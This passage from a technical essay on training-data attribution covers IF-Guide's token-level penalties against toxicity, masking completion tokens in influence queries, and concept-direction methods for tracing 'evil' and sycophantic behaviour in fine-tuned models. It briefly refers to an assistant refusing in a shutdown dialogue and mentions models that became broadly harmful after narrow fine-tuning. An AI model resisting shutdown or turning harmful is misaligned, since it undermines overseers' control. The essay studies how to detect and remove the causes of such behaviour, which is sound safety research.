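$$-\sum_{t \notin T} \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t}) \; + \; \beta \sum_{t \in T} \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t}).$$

With $\beta = 0$, the selected tokens still serve as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. Output-token influence describes exactly this change. Coalson and colleagues use $\beta = 1$, which reverses the usual gradient on each selected token.

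With values above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly. One likely reason is that $\log P$ has no lower limit. As the probability of a selected token falls, its factor $1 - p$ approaches 1, so the push against it never fades, unlike the push in favour of an ordinary token, which weakens as the model learns that token.

### Toxicity and fluency

Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch, three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B. Each made four passes over a billion tokens. They compared IF-Guide with four other methods:

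- Word filtering removes training examples that contain a word from a banned list.
- Toxicity filtering removes examples that the toxicity classifier flags.
- DPO fine-tunes the finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected completions.
- RAD uses a second model to steer the first away from toxic tokens as it generates text.

The results for Pythia-1B are typical. Accuracy here means predicting the last word of a passage.

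| Method | Share of prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 18.74 | 0.509 |
| Word filtering | 0.448 | 18.48 | 0.498 |
| Toxicity filtering | 0.357 | 18.58 | 0.491 |
| DPO | 0.433 | 19.14 | 0.544 |
| RAD | 0.138 | – | 0.522 |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 22.22 | 0.464 |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 0.020 | – | 0.474 |

Across the four models, IF-Guide reduced the share of prompts with a toxic completion by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. RAD, the strongest alternative, did better than IF-Guide on two other benchmarks made up almost entirely of harmless prompts.

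IF-Guide reduced fluency slightly in the smallest model but considerably in the larger ones. Perplexity rose by 0.93 for Pythia-160M and by 5.18 for Llama-3.2-1B. Pythia-1B with IF-Guide had higher perplexity and lower accuracy than Pythia-410M without it, so the loss outweighed the benefit of doubling the model's size. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training set and expect the loss to shrink with more data.

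Fine-tuning an existing model with IF-Guide was much less damaging. The experiments used models with up to 12 billion parameters and at most 800 million additional training tokens. Toxic completions became 3.9 to 10.8 times less common, while perplexity rose by at most 6.5% and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%.

The same classifier chose the toxic queries and judged the results, which could exaggerate the benefit. With a different classifier, built to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, the share for Pythia-1B fell from 0.563 to 0.230, a factor of 2.4 instead of 9. This was still a larger reduction than any other single method in the comparison achieved.

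### How much of the gain comes from the token scores?

Coalson and colleagues separated some of the components by retraining Pythia-410M:

| Training | Share of prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.575 | 20.80 |
| Full IF-Guide | 0.085 | 21.88 |
| Same tokens, ignored instead of penalised | 0.263 | 20.78 |
| Penalty on tokens with the highest plain influence scores | 0.434 | 21.04 |
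| Penalty on whole sequences chosen by the classifier | 0.211 | 88.43 |

Ignoring the selected tokens reduced toxicity by more than half without worsening perplexity. It also worked better than removing every example that the classifier flagged, which gave a share of 0.334. This is good evidence that the token scores identify useful targets. The penalty accounts for the rest of the improvement and for the loss of fluency.

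The version that used plain influence scores did much worse, but it left out both the subtraction of harmless text and the rules for selecting tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much the subtraction helped on its own.

Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one GPU before shortcuts, so Coalson and colleagues tried scoring tokens with a smaller model and training a larger one on those selected. With Pythia-160M and faster code, scoring took 7.5 hours. Only about 45% of the selected tokens were the same for any two scoring models, compared with 2% by chance. Yet switching the scoring model changed the share of prompts with a toxic completion by at most 0.045, so the exact tokens seem to matter less than their general kind.

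IF-Guide can work well even if many token scores are unreliable, because its effect comes from millions of tokens together. Its success is therefore better evidence that the scores are useful in aggregate than that the score of a particular word in a particular document is reliable.

IF-Guide also teaches a model to avoid the toxic tokens it penalises, which is different from never training the model on them. Coalson and colleagues took the average difference between Pythia-1B's final-layer activations on toxic and harmless prompts, and subtracted a multiple of it as the model generated text. The model trained with IF-Guide then produced a toxic completion for every prompt. They conclude that it had learned, at least in part, to suppress toxic text.

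## Measuring only the content-bearing tokens of a completion

Changing which training tokens count still leaves every token of the completion in the measurement. Most completions mix the words a researcher wants to explain with wording that would fit many other answers, and a document can score high just by making that ordinary wording more likely. One remedy is a measurement function that counts only the tokens that carry the fact or choice in question.

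The usual measurement function adds up the log-probabilities of all the completion's tokens. The masked version gives each token a weight $m_i$:

$$f_m(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log P(c_i \mid p, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

A weight of 1 keeps a token and a weight of 0 drops it. Because influence is linear in the query gradient, a document's masked score is the same weighted sum of its influence on each token:

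$$I_m(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \, I_i(d),$$

where $I_i(d)$ is the document's influence on completion token $c_i$, or one row sum in the table of token pairs.

In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "It is Paris". One training document is a forum thread about gardening, full of sentences that begin "It is". Another is an encyclopedia entry that states that Paris is the capital of France.

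| Document | "It" | "is" | "Paris" | Full score | Score for "Paris" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening thread | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The full score ranks the thread first, and the masked score ranks the entry first. Both rankings are correct, because the full score measures influence on the whole reply and the masked score measures influence on "Paris" alone. If the linear estimate holds, an extra copy of the thread would raise the probability of the whole reply by about 86%, and an extra copy of the entry would raise it by about 55%. For "Paris" alone, the increases would be 2% and 49%.

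A mask chosen in advance takes no more computation than an ordinary query, because the researcher only has to set the weights before the backward pass. Trying several masks takes one query per mask. Alternatively, the researcher can compute a separate score for each token on a short list of documents, then add up the scores each mask keeps.

### What a mask leaves in place

The dropped tokens still serve as context. The model processes "It is" before it predicts "Paris", and the gradient of that prediction flows back through the positions of "It" and "is". The masked score therefore estimates how a document affects the choice of "Paris" once the reply has begun "It is". It does not measure whether the model would begin that way or whether the model would name the city in a differently worded reply.

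Surface matching can also affect the score after masking. The sentence "It is Paris Fashion Week again" trains the model to predict "Paris" after "It is", so it could score highly despite containing no information about France. And a mask can't separate format from content when one token carries both, like the letter "B" in a multiple-choice answer.

The mask has to select loss terms, not positions, because the model predicts "Paris" at the position of "is". A researcher who kept only the gradient from the position of "Paris" would measure whatever comes after the answer, and would get zero if the completion ended there.

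With cosine similarity, masking completion tokens also changes the divisor, just as removing a token from a training document does. The score can rise even if the masked tokens contributed nothing to the dot product. The query vector's norm is the same for every document, so changing it can't alter the ranking for a single query, but it does matter when applying a fixed threshold or comparing scores between queries or masks.

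### Ways to choose the mask

Common rules for choosing tokens can disagree even on a short completion, such as "No, Lyon is not the capital. It is Paris." in response to the prompt "Is Lyon the capital of France?"

| Rule | Tokens it might keep |
|---|---|
| Answer span | "Paris" |
| Named entities | "Lyon", "Paris" |
| Nouns and adjectives | "Lyon", "capital", "Paris" |
| Probability below 0.5 | "Lyon" and "It", where other wording would fit as well |
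| Human or model annotation | "No", "not" or "Paris", depending on the question |

The answer span is the easiest choice when a dataset already marks the answers, and Yu and colleagues avoid the choice by using one-token answers. Measuring only the answer span fails when an earlier token already determines the answer. In the completion "The city with the Eiffel Tower, Paris", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.99, so no document could raise its log-probability by more than about 0.01. A document that taught the model the fact would have most of its influence on "Eiffel", which is outside the answer span. Similarly, when a model reasons at length before it answers, the final answer may only repeat a conclusion from the reasoning, so measuring only that answer would mostly capture copying.

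Software can find named entities, which suits questions about people and places. But it misses answers such as "blue" or "because ice expands", and it keeps names that the model copied from the prompt, like "Lyon" above.

Many names also consist of several tokens. The first token usually determines the name and the rest complete its spelling, although two candidate names may share a first token. Keeping all the tokens is safer, at least with cross-entropy, which gives little weight to the predictable later ones.

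Selecting by part of speech removes most stock wording, but it can also remove words that are essential to the meaning. In "The drug is not safe", a mask that keeps only nouns and adjectives drops "not". Search engines normally discard common function words, but Sindlinger and colleagues had to keep them for their BM25 baseline. Some of their sentence pairs differ only in such a word, and BM25 would otherwise have treated the two sentences as identical.

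A probability threshold needs no language tools, but it selects low-probability tokens, which are often not the ones that carry content. If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.3 and "Paris" 0.98, a threshold of 0.5 keeps "It" and drops the answer. The mask also changes from model to model, so a difference between two models' scores might come from measuring different tokens.

Annotation is the most flexible rule, since a person or a language model can mark "not" in one reply and "Paris" in another. But annotators may disagree, and one who has already seen the ranking can pick tokens that favour a particular document. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose an attribution method that supports their claim about the data, despite negative results from other methods. They could choose a mask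 in the same way, and a ten-token completion has 1,023 possible masks that keep at least one token. In the "It is Paris" example, keeping only "It is" gives the gardening thread 0.60 and the encyclopedia entry 0.04. Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing the mask before computing any scores and publishing the full score beside the masked one.

### When stock wording is part of the answer

Masking makes the most sense when a researcher wants to know where a fact came from. A long reply may contain 50 tokens of polite wording for each token of fact, so the polite wording can easily contribute more to the total influence than the fact does. IF-Guide handles common wording by subtracting a document's influence on harmless completions, but this requires a suitable collection of comparison texts, while masking requires only the completion.

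The main objection is that masking tokens changes what the score measures. The full score concerns why the model produced this particular text, and the text's style may be part of what needs explaining. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in a confident tone, the documents it learned that tone from are part of the explanation.

It may also be impossible to say which tokens carry the content. In the shutdown dialogue, each word of the assistant's "That is unfortunate news" would fit thousands of other conversations, so most of the rules above would drop some or all of these words, even though together they start the refusal.

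I think the case for masking is therefore good for short, checkable facts and much weaker for attitudes and intentions.

### Retraining without a construction or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues contrast two sentences, which works much like a mask. Without normalisation, a document's influence on the shared opening "The boy hurt" cancels exactly, leaving its influence on "himself" minus its influence on "herself", plus the effect on anything that follows.

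The cancellation is incomplete because Sindlinger and colleagues scale each gradient to unit length. If the shared words contribute 0.50 to both dot products and the two query gradients have lengths 5 and 4, the shared words leave 0.50/5 − 0.50/4 = −0.025, before dividing by the length of the document's gradient.

They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. For each of four grammatical constructions, they removed the sentences containing it and trained a second model from scratch. They kept the test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then ranked a sample of five million training sentences by influence. The table gives the results for the largest training set, using K-FAC, which did best on all four constructions.

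| Construction | Example | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after filtering | Share of top ten with the construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Question word next to its noun | "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

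The result for words like "anymore" comes from only 33 test pairs. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, but the filter for that construction was a list of words. It counted any sentence with "himself" as correct, so a search for the word that distinguishes the two test sentences was almost certain to succeed.

Splitting words into multiple tokens also affected the results. The tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives whole. When Sindlinger and colleagues judged what a model had learned by the average log-probability per token instead of the total, the number of usable reflexive pairs fell from 354 to 222, and the share of correct sentences in K-FAC's top ten rose from 30% to 46%.

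The comparison most relevant to masking is between ranking by the contrast and ranking by the correct sentence alone. The two did about equally well for "there" sentences and questions, but the contrast found many more of the right sentences for reflexives and words like "anymore". This suggests that shared wording can hide the influence on a small but important word. However, the improvement may come partly from subtracting the influence on the wrong alternative, which a mask doesn't do.

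### What the other influential sentences had in common

Many of the top-ranked sentences without the construction still shared something relevant with the query. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both link "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For words like "anymore", some sentences contained a negation but no such word, or the reverse.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar experiment with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed sentences that mention both entities in a fact, or just one of them unless that entity was too common. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three wordings. In a model trained on Wikipedia, filtering lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in the data. This left 261 facts for the influence test.

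At most 26% of the top ten sentences for these facts mentioned both entities, or at most 35% for the model trained on the openly licensed text. Rankings based on the contrast were similar to those based on the correct sentence alone. Masking might therefore change little for a short factual statement, which has almost no stock wording to remove.

For the Wikipedia model with K-FAC, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, and most of them named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the scaling of gradients to unit length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

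A mask that keeps only the answer tokens wouldn't necessarily remove such sentences. If the answer were "Buenos Aires", the mask would keep those tokens, and the fragment trains the model to predict them. Documents about other answers can also matter. Removing sentences about Warsaw sometimes helped the filtered model give Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because Warsaw no longer competed with it.

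### Stated confidence

Researchers can choose the right tokens in principle and still measure too much. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked what leads a model to say how confident it is. The model answers a question, then gives a probability between 0 and 1 that its answer is correct.

For each question, they used BM25 to find ten "content examples", which are training examples that resemble the question and answer, and ten "confidence examples", which resemble the request for a probability and the model's response. They compared the influence of every content example with that of every confidence example. Their ratio is the number of comparisons in which the content example has more influence divided by the number in which it has less, so a value below 1 means that confidence examples usually have more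 influence.

The influence score is the cosine similarity of embedding gradients. On the query side, the loss covers the question, the answer, the request and the stated probability together. Xia and colleagues also repeated the calculation without the stated probability. These are the ratios over five question-answering benchmarks, with pretraining and later training data combined:

| Model | Everything included | Without the stated probability |
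|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 1.17 |

The small differences, which Xia and colleagues take as evidence that their method is robust, also mean that the score hardly depends on the tokens it is supposed to explain. A training example that contains "probability" and "correct" can score highly because it resembles the request, regardless of what it teaches the model about confidence. Their interpretation of the OLMo2-13B result, that the model may imitate expressions of certainty, therefore needs support from a more specific measurement.

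A mask would keep only the tokens of the stated probability, such as "0.9", and leave the rest as context. Even then, a document could raise the score by making the model more likely to answer with a decimal number. Subtracting the log-probability of "0.5" from that of "0.9" would come closer to measuring confidence.

### Traits that no token carries

For a trait such as malice or flattery, there may be no suitable tokens to keep. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the model's internal activations instead. They start with a direction $v$ in the activations of layer $\ell$ that represents the trait, found for example by training a simple classifier on the activations. The measurement function is the extent to which the activations $a_\ell$ on a test text $x$ point in that direction:

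$$f_v(\theta) = v^{\top} a_\ell(x; \theta).$$

The gradient of this number replaces the usual query gradient, and the rest of the influence calculation stays the same. The modified calculation took 1,170 seconds on 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated the replies for "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across four datasets, their method separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did.

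In one example of the problem with stock wording, a fine-tuned model asked about revenge recommended violence, but its reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training data by sparse autoencoder features. The top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking when they used ordinary influence functions, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when they used the "evil" direction. In its summary of *Concept Influence*, the research organisation FAR.AI blames "distractor" tokens for the generic results.

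The advantage was less clear on OASST1, a collection of real conversations for training assistants. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Kowal and colleagues then trained on only the examples that each method ranked safest. Their method did better than ordinary influence functions when they kept more than 10% of the data. When they kept very little, it did slightly worse, but the difference was within the margin of error. The best result came from a much simpler method that checks how far each example's activations point in the "evil" direction. With 5% of the data, it matched the instruction-following score from training on the full dataset and kept the "evil" score at 0.8.

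Using a concept direction shifts the problem from choosing tokens to choosing a direction. If the direction for "evil" also responds to a dramatic writing style, the method will find dramatic documents. The score also misses anything a document changes in layers after $\ell$, because the activation at layer $\ell$ depends only on the parameters up to that layer. Since the model has activations at every token, the researcher still has to decide where in the text to measure them.

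### A test of masked against full completions

Nobody seems to have published a direct retraining test of masked against full completions. The closest work is *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, which searches for training examples similar to a small set of unsafe texts. It argues that stop words and harmless facts obscure the tokens that make a text unsafe, so its method reduces this noise in both the unsafe texts and the training examples. This significantly improved the filtering of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and the detection of gender bias.

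These improvements support the idea that neutral wording interferes with measuring influence. But the method changes how both the training examples and the target are handled, and finding unsafe examples is a different task from explaining one completion. The comparison of loss functions in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* doesn't test this idea either, because it varied how each token's probability entered the score, not which tokens counted.

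A retraining test could decide the matter:

1. Fine-tune a model on documents that state invented facts, mixed with chatty documents that use the same stock phrases but contain none of the facts.
2. Generate several hundred completions and have annotators mark the content-bearing tokens before anyone computes a score.
3. Rank the documents by the full score, the masked score, and a score that keeps the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Include BM25 as a baseline.
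4. For each ranking, remove the same amount of text from the top and retrain with several random seeds.
5. Measure the fall in the log-probability of the marked tokens, and how often the model still answers reworded questions correctly.

The masked ranking should do well on the log-probability of the marked tokens, because it estimates that quantity. The reworded questions are the more important test, because they show whether the model learned the fact from the removed documents. Masking would be worthwhile if removing the documents with the highest masked scores made the model answer incorrectly, while removing those with the highest full scores mainly changed its phrasing. If both removals damaged the answers equally, the full score would be good enough. The completions should vary in length, because a mask can remove only two words from "It is Paris" but may remove nearly 200 from a long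 reply.
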